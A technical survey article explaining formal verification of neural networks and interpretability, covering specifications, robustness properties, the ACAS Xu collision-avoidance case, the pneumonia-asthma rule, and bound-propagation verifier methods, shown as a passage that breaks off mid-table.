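# Formal Verification of Machine-Learning Software and the Demand for Interpretable Models

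## What it means to verify a trained model, and to interpret one

Formal verification of machine-learning software is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained model, or the software around it, meets a requirement on every input in a stated set. Interpretability work aims to let people understand how a model reaches its outputs. Both respond to the fact that nobody wrote down the rules a trained model follows. Demand for proofs comes largely from aviation and the car industry, which want to use learned software where conventional software already has to pass strict checks. Demand for interpretability comes from medicine, lending and criminal justice, where a model's output can affect someone's treatment, credit or liberty.

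### A program that nobody wrote

Most verification research concerns neural networks. A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers (weights), adds constants (biases) and passes each result through a simple fixed function, usually ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. The trained network is an ordinary mathematical function, and networks of the same shape differ only in their weights and biases.

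Two small networks in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) show how little a reader may learn from a network's weights. Both have two inputs, three hidden units and one output. The first has weights of 1, −1 or 0 and computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The last two terms add up to x₂, so the output is the larger of the two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the pair (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). It appears to compute a slightly inaccurate maximum, but this is not apparent from its weights, and networks in practical use can have millions of them.

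In the deductive method of conventional program verification, as *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes it, the programmer supplies the source code and a requirement in formal logic, and often has to add notes on what must hold at intermediate points, such as every pass through a loop. A tool then turns these into conditions for a solver to prove. The programmer can write such notes because the code follows a plan, which a trained neural network lacks. The network's source code is a short routine of multiplications and additions, much the same whatever the network is for. Proving that this routine never overruns its memory doesn't show whether the network can tell a pedestrian from a shadow.

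Often there is no written requirement either. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the traditional view that machine learning is for tasks where example inputs and outputs exist but no general algorithm does. Bollig argues that proving a classifier of animal pictures correct would require a mathematical statement of when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who had one would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties, mainly that small changes to an input don't change the model's decision.

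Proofs about networks are still possible because, as Bollig points out, networks follow a precise sequence of instructions. But the programmer's guidance is no longer available, so the search for a proof has to rely on the numbers alone.

### Proof, test, validation, certification

A specification states precisely which inputs a property covers and what must be true of their outputs. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, write it as a precondition and a postcondition. A network f meets the specification if, for every input x that satisfies the precondition, f(x) satisfies the postcondition. A counterexample is an input that satisfies the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. Formal verification means either proving that the network meets the specification or finding a counterexample.

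Bollig's second network is small enough to do this by hand. One possible specification is that the output must differ from the larger input by at most 0.1 whenever both inputs are between 0 and 10. The pairs (3, 2) and (4, 9) pass, with errors of 0.049 and 0.026. The error at (4, 93) is 0.21, but that pair is outside the specified range, so it doesn't count as a violation. The network still fails at (10, 0), where it returns 10.853 because one hidden unit receives a negative number and ReLU cuts it to zero.

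For every pair from this set in which the second input is at least as large as the first, one hidden unit outputs zero and the other two never receive a negative number, so the network reduces to 0.9972x₂ − 0.0048x₁ + 0.07. This differs from the true maximum, x₂, by 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂, which stays between −0.006 and 0.07 when both inputs lie between 0 and 10. The calculation proves this bound for infinitely many pairs, including all those that no tester would ever try.

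A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs automatically. It may report that the property holds, give a counterexample showing that it fails, or report that it could not decide. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound.

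Rice's theorem shows that no tool can decide correctness precisely for every program. Urban and Miné explain that toolmakers must therefore give up full automation, generality, or completeness. They treat soundness as a requirement of all formal methods, though even a sound tool may reason about an idealised version of the program. Rice's theorem does not apply to simple layered ReLU networks. Bollig shows that an algorithm can always decide whether such a network meets a specification, if the specification uses only linear arithmetic and logic. But this can be slow. Urban and Miné reported in 2021 that complete methods generally needed several hours for networks of hundreds or thousands of neurons. Incomplete methods, which use approximate bounds on the network's output, run faster but sometimes fail to prove a true property.

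Testing, by contrast, runs the model on some inputs and checks the results. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) presents testing as a complement to verification that needs less computation and can handle much larger networks, but gives no guarantee. Testers can, for example, choose inputs that activate as many of the network's neurons as possible. A failed test reveals a fault as conclusively as a verifier's counterexample does, but even a thousand passed tests don't rule out a failure on the next input, as the pair (10, 0) shows on a small scale.

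Validation means checking whether the specification is the right one. No proof can settle that, since a pointless property can be proved just as validly as a useful one.

Certification is approval by an authority. As Huang and colleagues describe it, a manufacturer must demonstrate to a body such as the European Aviation Safety Agency, before deployment, that its product meets a set of high-level requirements. Proofs can be part of that evidence. According to Urban and Miné, the aviation software standard DO-178C began to allow formal methods in the 2010s, with an emphasis on sound ones. They also note that machine learning fits the certification process badly, because the standards call for predictable, traceable development and training is highly non-deterministic.

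Kwiatkowska and Zhang, like many other researchers, use "certification" to mean the proof itself, so a paper may call a network certified even if no authority has ever reviewed it.

### What people want when they ask for interpretability

Huang and colleagues define trustworthiness as requiring both certification before use and explanation. They follow the example of industries where investigators must be able to account for a product's unexpected behaviour once it is in service. However, it is much harder to define what counts as an explanation than what counts as a proof.

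In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers often called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and argued that the word covers several distinct ideas. Some authors want grounds for trusting a model, while others want hints of cause and effect in the data or a way to judge whether the model will still work when conditions change. Others want useful information for a human decision-maker, or a way to check that decisions are fair. Meeting one of these aims does not guarantee meeting another. A list of similar past patients may give a doctor all she needs without explaining how the model works, but someone who wants to contest an algorithmic decision needs reasons specific enough to refute.

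Lipton finds that the various demands for interpretability all arise when the score that training optimises leaves out something people care about and struggle to express formally. A hiring model, for example, should be ethical and lawful as well as accurate, but nobody can simply add ethics to the score. Verification is held up by a similar problem, the lack of a specification.

A model is interpretable if a person can follow its own workings. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) gives the example of a short rule list for stroke risk. The reader goes down the list until a condition fits the patient and reads off the risk beside it. A patient who fits none gets the figure on the last line, 8.7%. Lipton's strictest definition requires that a person, given the input and the model's parameters, could work through every calculation in reasonable time. By that definition, a model's size matters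 more than its type, since a long rule list can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

A looser version requires only that each part of the model have an intuitive meaning, but Lipton warns that such meanings are fragile. For example, in a linear model, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or weak immunity.

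A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. It might be a sentence of text, a heat map of the pixels that most influenced an image classifier, or a set of similar examples. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), such explanations concern how the model behaved and why, without seeking to reveal how it functions. Their advantage is that engineers can keep an accurate but opaque model and explain it later. However, because the explanation is separate from the model's computation, the two may not match. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes.

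Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained network's internal parts to find the computation they carry out. Researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of the parts that they claim produces a particular behaviour. The work starts after training, as post hoc explanation does, but it studies the mechanism itself. Lipton allows that his own division between transparency and post hoc methods is not absolute, and he describes an early experiment in this direction. Researchers altered an input image to increase the activity of chosen hidden units in an image classifier. For some units, dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the training images included so many animals. The result suggests what those units respond to, but it falls well short of explaining how the network reaches a decision.

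### Three cases where the properties come apart

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and an early prototype used neural networks. Each network took the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder as input and produced a navigation advisory. Urban and Miné report that Katz and colleagues applied a verifier called Reluplex to these networks, which had six hidden layers and 300 neurons each. The runs took hours, and in one case more than two days. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, handled each ACAS Xu benchmark within an hour.

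Both tools search for an input that would break the property, treating a neuron's "on" and "off" states as separate cases where necessary. With 300 neurons there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations of states, but a successful search examines only a tiny fraction of them. If the search rules out every possible counterexample, the property holds throughout the stated set, and the network is verified by the definitions above. The network is still as opaque as before, because the result includes no reason, in terms a pilot would recognise, why it advises one turn over another. Nobody had to understand the weights to obtain the result.

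*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the opposite case, a mid-1990s project to predict pneumonia patients' probability of death so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Patients could have died if hospitals had used the rule to decide whom to send home.

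The rule was interpretable, since anyone could read it, and its faithfulness was not in question because it was itself the computation. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, argue that the mistake was estimating the wrong quantity. The data could show how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but the researchers wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive without it. They had openly assumed that the two probabilities would be close for low-risk patients, but for asthmatics they were far apart. In the terms used here, this is a failure of validation, and a proof that the model matched its data perfectly would not have corrected it. Lasko and colleagues also object to Caruana and colleagues' proposal to delete or reverse the asthma term by hand, because the edited model still estimates the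 wrong quantity.

They do agree that readability exposed the problem, and that matters for verification too. A verifier could check the specification "Recording asthma for a patient never lowers the predicted risk" on an opaque network, but somebody has to think of it first. The pneumonia researchers thought of asthma because a readable model had shown them the pattern. They worried that they had missed other problems, and they were right. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the data held similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which the rule-based system never picked up and the neural network of the 1990s probably did. The researchers recognised these patterns only in a later readable model, so reading the rule-based system had been an unreliable guide to what the neural network had learned.

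Lipton uses a system by Krening and colleagues to show how an explanation can convince without being faithful. One model plays a game, and a second model turns the first one's internal state into a verbal account of its strategy. The developers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given, an objective that did not require the explanations to match how the first model chose its moves. Lipton concludes that the explanations may not describe the real decisions, however plausible they appear. He reports no measured failure, but the reasoning applies to any explainer that learns from human approval or human examples.

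To find out whether such an account is faithful, someone has to state exactly what it claims about the model and for which inputs, and then check the claim, which amounts to writing a specification and verifying it. In the pneumonia case, interpretability helped verification instead, because reading the model led to a property worth checking. Neither verification nor interpretability automatically provides the other. Whether either can be made to do so, for which models, and with what trade-offs remains an open question.

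## The properties that can be written down and proved

Almost every specification for a trained network f combines a precondition P with a postcondition Q:

for every input x, if x satisfies P, then f(x) satisfies Q.

In practice P and Q usually consist of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". The annual contest for verifiers, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, uses a shared file format that states the conditions a counterexample must meet instead of the property itself. A verifier proves the property by showing that no counterexample exists.

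The file format limits what a specification can contain. A specification cannot directly compare an output with an input, so it could not require the output of Bollig's small network to stay within 0.1 of the larger input. Researchers who needed such a comparison for an aircraft-taxiing controller added connections that copy the inputs to the output layer. Another group needed sines and cosines to check predictions about a power grid, so they built those formulas into the network. In both cases, part of the requirement is built into the network being tested, where a mistake would be as harmful as one in the specification file.

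### Local robustness

Kwiatkowska and Zhang define local robustness around a labelled example x₀ as follows:

for every x, if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x) = y.

Here fᵢ(x) is the network's score for class i, "argmax" picks the class with the highest score, and y is the correct class. The bars stand for a distance, and ε is the radius within which the decision must not change.

For images, the usual distance is the largest change to any single number. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. If these numbers run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1/255 allows each to rise or fall by one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. One of the contest's benchmarks uses this radius on small photographs. The changes are too small for a person to notice, but the set can contain more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ different digital images,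 too many to test individually.

The failures that a proof of local robustness rules out depend on how distance is measured. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after one pixel turns green. Under the usual distance, a large change to one pixel falls outside a small radius, so such a proof would not have ruled out this failure. The change would fall inside the radius if the distance counted changed pixels.

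The radius can't be very large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a uniform mid-grey image lies within 0.5 of every possible image. A network that was robust at that radius around both a photograph of a dog and one of a cat would have to classify the grey image as both. The property also has to be local, because a useful classifier can't be robust around every image, even at a tiny radius. Any image can turn into any other through a long series of tiny changes, so if no tiny change ever altered the decision, all images would get the same label.

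The largest radius at which the decision stays the same is called the maximal safe radius, and it varies from input to input. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary inputs to one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Three were robust at a radius of 0.1, but another lost robustness between 0.025 and 0.05. Larger radii also took longer to check. For one input, the time rose from 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 to about four hours at 0.1.

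Katz and colleagues defined robustness as giving all inputs near x₀ the same label as x₀, whether or not that label is right. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign is therefore robust at that image if it makes the same mistake on all nearby images.

### Ten properties for a collision-avoidance system

The ACAS Xu networks were meant to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, whose size raised concerns about the memory available in certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks together need less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). It takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder (ρ), the direction to the intruder (θ), the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own (ψ), and the two speeds (v_own and v_int). It returns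 five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and the others for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. In words, property 3 requires that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not output "clear of conflict". In symbols, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

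if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then f_clear(x) > minᵢ fᵢ(x).

The proof covers 42 networks and excludes the three for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remained before the loss of vertical separation.

The property is modest. At these speeds the two aircraft would meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn of 3 degrees per second, started at once, would move the aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet in that time. The postcondition also doesn't specify the direction of the turn. A network may therefore satisfy the property and still allow collisions, although violating it would be a plain defect.

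A property's description in words can also be much broader than its formula, so anyone who reads only the description would greatly overestimate what the proof covers. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a worked example for engineers, describes property 6 as requiring the network to advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is sufficiently far away. The formula applies only if the intruder is also at least 40 degrees off the aircraft's nose and its heading is within about 0.3 degrees of directly opposite, a range that covers less than a thousandth of all possible headings.

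Two of the ten properties failed. One was Property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The specification had been too strict, and the researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory.

Property 8 applies to one network when the previous advisory was "weak left" and the vertical separation is large. In a specified region, the network should either repeat "weak left" or output "clear of conflict". The verifier found an input for which the network did neither, contradicting the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network to fix it.

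Broad properties were harder to prove or disprove. The verifier ran out of time on Property 7, for example, which forbids strong turns across the whole range of distances, directions and headings when vertical separation is large.

### Monotonicity, stability and fairness

A function is monotone if raising a certain input can only move the output in one direction. The aerospace company Collins Aerospace contributed three networks to the contest that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component, such as a bearing, from a series of sensor readings. If rising vibration is a sign of wear, for instance, then more vibration should never lengthen the estimate:

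for every x, if x shows the same readings as x₀ but with more vibration, then f(x) ≤ f(x₀).

Collins's monotonicity properties cover shifts of 5% to 20% from specific test readings. Since each test reading x₀ is fixed, f(x₀) is a known number, and the property fits the standard form. The company also supplied "if-then" properties, which require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the sensor readings are within given ranges.

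For a controller, the important property is often stability, which means that the system returns to its target state and stays there. Engineers commonly prove it with a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every state of the system. The number is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If V falls at every step from every state in a region that the system can't leave, the system settles at the target. One contest benchmark applies this approach to a neural controller for a quadrotor drone. It divides the work into rings:

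for every state x, if c₁ < V(x) < c₂, then V(next(x)) < V(x),

where next(x) is the state one step later. The benchmark's designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. A proof therefore applies to the imitation, and carries over to a real drone only if the imitation is close enough.

Individual fairness is the requirement that a model treat similar people alike. A lender might want a guarantee that changing an applicant's sex, and nothing else, never changes the decision:

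for all x and x′, if x and x′ differ only in sex, then f(x) and f(x′) give the same decision.

This property involves two inputs that both vary, so one copy of the network isn't enough. Katz and colleagues had the same difficulty with what they call global robustness, which requires that the scores for any two nearby inputs differ by at most a set amount. They treated two side-by-side copies of the network as one larger network. The same construction works for fairness, and for the requirement that recording asthma never lower a pneumonia patient's predicted risk. But it doubles the number of ReLUs, and the search is no longer confined to a small region. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

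Deciding who counts as similar is also difficult. A lending model that never receives the applicant's sex as an input passes the test automatically, even if it can infer sex from occupation.

### The specification problem

Most of these properties can be written down because the inputs are quantities with known meanings, such as a distance in feet. A pixel's brightness has no such meaning by itself. Nobody can write "this image shows a pedestrian" as a formula over pixels, for the same reason that Bollig gave for pictures of dogs. A pedestrian may be near or far, half hidden behind a car, or carrying an umbrella, and no known list of inequalities separates all images with pedestrians from images without them.

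Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from an image that a person has labelled, for example as a pedestrian, and requiring the model to give the same label to almost identical images. However, the distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity. Moving a sharp photograph sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but some pixels along every edge switch from dark to light, which puts the new image far outside the small radius that the specification covers. A photograph of a different pedestrian on a different street is even further outside it.

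*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human or sends it a medical query. EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when users ask, so missing such a question could have legal consequences. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a small network then classifies it. The aim is for sentences with similar meanings to have similar embeddings. Each embedding here has 30 numbers, so it is a point in a 30-dimensional space. A specification marks out a box in that space and requires the network to classify every point in it correctly. Some of the same researchers contributed a benchmark of 1,080 such problems, called safeNLP, to the contest.

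But the requirement people care about is for sentences, and most points in a box don't correspond to any sentence. There is also no way to turn a point back into a sentence to see what the box covers. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. To measure it, they generated thousands of variants of the original sentences, with changes such as misspellings and repeated, dropped or reordered words, and counted how many fell inside the boxes. The table shows their results for networks with ordinary training and a verifier called ERAN.

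| Boxes | Human-or-bot questions: boxes proved | Human-or-bot questions: variants inside | Medical queries: boxes proved | Medical queries: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.005 around each sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Radius 0.05 around each sentence | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Fitted around variants of each sentence | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
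| One box around the whole class, trimmed to exclude other sentences | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

The smallest boxes are the easiest to prove, but for medical queries they contain just 10 of the 11,209 variants. Reporting only the share of boxes proved would make these nearly empty boxes look best. The boxes fitted around variants give a better balance between being provable and containing variants. Casadio and colleagues raised the share of boxes proved to 45.12% for human-or-bot questions and 82.24% for medical queries by training the networks on the worst points in such boxes and switching to the complete verifier Marabou.

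Even so, the 47.67% figure counts variants in all the boxes, including those for which the proof failed, so proofs probably cover a smaller share. The researchers also made the test variants with the same kinds of edits they had used to shape the boxes, so real users' phrasings may fall outside the boxes more often.

The gap can also cause the opposite error, where a box includes sentences that don't belong. Casadio and colleagues asked the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One of its answers was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which isn't a question about the chatbot's identity. If that sentence fell inside a proved box, the proof would guarantee that the network misclassified it. A counterexample is also less informative here than it was for ACAS Xu, because it may be a point that doesn't correspond to any sentence.

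### From "verified" to "safe"

The argument "the model is verified, therefore it is safe" relies on several premises:

1. The verifier is right about the network, and the installed software computes the same function. A sound verifier establishes what is true of the network as a mathematical object. Rounding errors and faulty code can still make the installed version behave differently.
2. The formula means what its readers think it means. Property 6 shows how a short description can hide narrow conditions.
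3. The postcondition describes good behaviour. The ACAS Xu researchers changed their minds about this for property 2.
4. Every input that the model receives in use satisfies the precondition. The proof takes the precondition as given, so it provides no evidence of how often it holds.
5. The input describes the world correctly. If a sensor reports an intruder at 15,000 feet when it is at 1,500, a network can satisfy its specification and still give terrible advice.
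6. Good outputs lead to safe outcomes. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the networks' advisories avoids collisions.
7. The proved properties cover every way in which the model could cause harm. Ten properties held in full would still leave open whether an eleventh was missing.

The proof supports only the first of these premises. The others need separate evidence, such as flight trials, sensor tests and expert review of the specification.

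### Three ways to narrow the gap

Engineers can specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of the network alone. For a car with automatic emergency braking, they can require a minimum distance from other objects at all times. This requirement uses positions and speeds, so nobody has to define a pedestrian in pixels. Engineers can then work out which recognition errors would violate it. For example, briefly missing a pedestrian may be harmless at 200 metres but not at 20.

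The contest's power-grid benchmark works similarly. Its networks predict how to run the generators, and the specification requires those predictions to stay within physical limits on power flow, generation and voltage. One can write down these limits without knowing the ideal answer for each case.

The drawback is that the proof now depends on a model of the surroundings. If the model allows other drivers to do anything, no braking system can be proved safe, because another driver could always ram the car. But the proof leaves out real dangers if the model rules out too much.

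Another approach uses a generative model, a network that produces images, to describe realistic changes. In one contest benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the specification requires this estimate to stay close to the requested distance. The verifier therefore searches over five inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and covers only images the generator can produce. Another benchmark uses a generator that slants handwritten digits, a change that usually falls outside a small pixel radius.

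This makes the precondition more realistic, but only as far as the generator is accurate. If the generator never produces fog, the proof doesn't cover fog. In the vehicle benchmark, the network that estimates distance was trained together with the generator, so a successful proof shows that the two networks agree, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with measured distances on a real road.

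A third approach is to check the precondition while the system is running. For ACAS Xu, the software only has to compare five numbers with their limits and switch to a backup, such as the lookup table, if any of them is out of range. This check can't detect a faulty sensor, but it stops the system from relying on a proof outside its stated range.

A program can do the same check for sentences, since it can easily test whether an embedding lies inside a proved box. But even the boxes fitted around variants did not contain more than half of the test variants in both datasets, so the chatbot would often need its backup.

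A new photograph will almost never lie within a tiny radius of a labelled one. The system could instead run a verifier on each new image as it arrives, but the contest allows up to 100 seconds per image in some benchmarks, which is far too slow for a moving car. Even a fast verifier could show only that the decision is stable, not that it is correct, because nobody has labelled the new image.

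## How a proof about a neural network is found

A specification usually covers far too many inputs to try one by one, so a verifier has to calculate with whole sets of inputs at once. One small function is enough to show the main techniques:

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x, for x between −1 and 1.

This is a network with one input, two ReLUs and one output, plus a connection that carries x straight to the output. The specification requires g(x) to stay within 0.1 of zero, and it does. If x is positive, the first ReLU returns x and the second returns zero, so the output is x − 0 − x = 0. The output is also zero when x is negative. A person can see this quickly because the formula is short, but a verifier needs a procedure that would also work on a network with thousands of ReLUs.

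### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest procedure carries a lower and an upper bound through the network, one operation at a time:

1. x lies in [−1, 1], and so does −x.
2. ReLU cuts off the negative part, so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1].
3. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is at least 0 − 1 and at most 1 − 0, so it lies in [−1, 1].
4. Subtracting x, which lies in [−1, 1], gives [−2, 2].

The computed range of [−2, 2] is sound, since g never leaves it, but it is far too wide because interval arithmetic treats the three appearances of x as unrelated numbers. For g to reach −2, ReLU(−x) would have to be 1, which happens only at x = −1, while the x in the last term would have to be +1. The specification allows only [−0.1, 0.1], so the verifier has to return "unknown".

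Researchers call this interval bound propagation. It takes little more time than running the network, but in a deep network the slack from each layer widens the bounds in the next. To tighten the bounds, the framework Newcomb and Ochoa describe in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* runs several incomplete verifiers side by side and, for each neuron, passes on only the overlap of their ranges.

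### Straight lines in place of ReLUs

Tighter bounds require some record of how each quantity depends on x. Linear relaxation provides one by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the ReLU simply returns z, and if u is at most zero, it returns zero. Neither case needs an approximation. If z can have either sign, the ReLU is "unstable", and these bounds hold:

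αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

Both ReLUs in g have l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. To find a lower bound for g, the verifier replaces ReLU(x), which has a plus sign, with its lower line, and ReLU(−x), which has a minus sign, with its upper line:

g(x) ≥ αx − (1 − x)/2 − x = (α − ½)x − ½.

With α = 0, this bound falls to −1 at x = 1. With α = 1, it falls to −1 at x = −1. With α = ½, the terms in x cancel and the bound is −½ everywhere, which is the best available. The upper bound works the same way. ReLU(x) now takes its upper line and ReLU(−x) takes a lower line with slope α′:

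g(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + α′x − x = (α′ − ½)x + ½.

The best slope is again ½, so g lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. This interval is a quarter as wide as the one from interval arithmetic, but it is still too wide to prove the specification.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues turned this idea into a method called CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). CROWN starts from the output, replaces the ReLUs of the last hidden layer with lines, collects terms, and repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs are left. The same calculation gives the limits l and u for each hidden neuron, treating that neuron as the output. The final bound is a linear function of the inputs, so its minimum over a box is its value at the centre minus the radius times the sum of the absolute coefficients. CROWN also encloses curved activation functions such as the sigmoid between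 lines. In 2018, it could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

An earlier method, Fast-Lin, required the two lines to be parallel. For g, this gives a slope of ½, which happens to be ideal. CROWN chooses the lower line's slope separately for each neuron, and in the researchers' tests this enlarged the radius they could guarantee by up to 26%. In *Fast and Complete* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the slopes step by step to improve the final bound, much as training adjusts weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound even if the search stops early.

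However, no choice of slopes can bring g below 0.5. At x = 0, both ReLUs return zero, but the lines allow either to return anything up to 0.5. A linear programming solver, which finds the exact optimum under linear constraints, gets the same answer from the triangle formed by 0, z and the upper line. Xu and colleagues point out that in deeper networks, adjustable slopes can do better than such a solver because they also tighten l and u for the hidden neurons, which the solver treats as fixed. This advantage does not apply to g, which has only one hidden layer.

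A constraint that links the two ReLUs does help. The equation ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x is true for every x, and adding it to the triangles gives g = 0 immediately. Extra constraints that hold for the real network but rule out part of the relaxation are called cutting planes. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses them. Finding a useful one is hard because a network with thousands of ReLUs has millions of pairs.

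### Abstract interpretation, zonotopes and star sets

All these bounds are examples of abstract interpretation, a theory that Cousot and Cousot developed in the late 1970s for conventional programs. Urban and Miné explain that the analyser replaces the exact set of values a program can produce with a simpler shape that contains it. Anything true of every value in the shape is then true of every value the program can produce. Intervals take the least computation. Polyhedra can express linear relations between variables but take much more. The choice of shape also matters for conventional software, where the Astrée analyser for aircraft code combines more than 40 kinds.

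For neural networks, a common compromise is the zonotope. It describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of "noise terms", each of which can be anything from −1 to 1, and different quantities can share the same noise term. In the example, x is just a noise term e. The usual zonotope for a ReLU is the band between two parallel lines, so each ReLU adds an error term of its own:

ReLU(x) = 0.5e + 0.25 + 0.25e₁

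ReLU(−x) = −0.5e + 0.25 + 0.25e₂

Subtracting the second line from the first, and then subtracting e, leaves g = 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The shared term e cancels, but the two error terms don't, because they vary independently. CORA and PyRAT, two of the tools that Kaulen and colleagues describe, rely on zonotopes.

Like a zonotope, a star set has a centre and a list of directions, but it adds linear constraints on how far one may go in each direction. It can therefore represent the triangle around a ReLU, which for g has half the area of the zonotope's band. The verifier can also calculate the output exactly by splitting the set in two whenever a ReLU could be either on or off, then following each part separately. For g, the parts are x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, and the output is exactly zero in both. In the worst case, the number of parts doubles with every ReLU. The tools nnenum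 and NNV use star sets. When a property fails, NNV's exact mode can construct the complete set of inputs that violate it, which tells an engineer much more than a single counterexample would.

### Branch and bound

Rather than following every part exactly, a verifier can start with cheap bounds and split the problem only where they fail. For g, splitting at x = 0 is enough:

- If x lies in [0, 1], the first ReLU is always on and the second always off, so g(x) = x − 0 − x = 0.
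- If x lies in [−1, 0], the first is always off and the second always on, so g(x) = 0 − (−x) − x = 0.

Neither case contains an unstable ReLU, so the lines fit exactly and the property is proved. In general, branch and bound computes bounds for each case, discards the cases where the bounds prove the property, and splits the others again. It stops when no cases remain or it finds a counterexample.

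The result depends on both where the verifier splits the range and how it computes bounds. Splitting at 0.5 would have settled the right-hand part, but the best lines on [−1, 0.5] would still have given only [−⅓, ⅓]. Interval arithmetic is inconclusive even after the ideal split, because on [0, 1] it gives [0, 1] − 0 − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. To prove the property, it would have to cut the range into 20 pieces of width 0.1. For five inputs, a grid that fine has 3.2 million boxes, and a photograph has far too many inputs for this to be feasible.

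Splitting the input range suits networks with few inputs, such as controllers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, reports that a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of the resulting boxes at once. For image classifiers, verifiers usually split on ReLUs instead. They pick an unstable ReLU, often by estimating how much splitting it would improve the bound, and treat "on" and "off" as two cases.

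But the condition "this neuron's input is positive" generally cuts across the input box at an angle, and simple bound propagation still works with the whole box. The four combinations for g show what can go wrong:

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Inputs for which this happens | Formula for g |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x ≥ 0 | x − 0 − x = 0 |
| off | on | x ≤ 0 | 0 − (−x) − x = 0 |
| on | on | only x = 0 | x − (−x) − x = x |
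| off | off | only x = 0 | 0 − 0 − x = −x |

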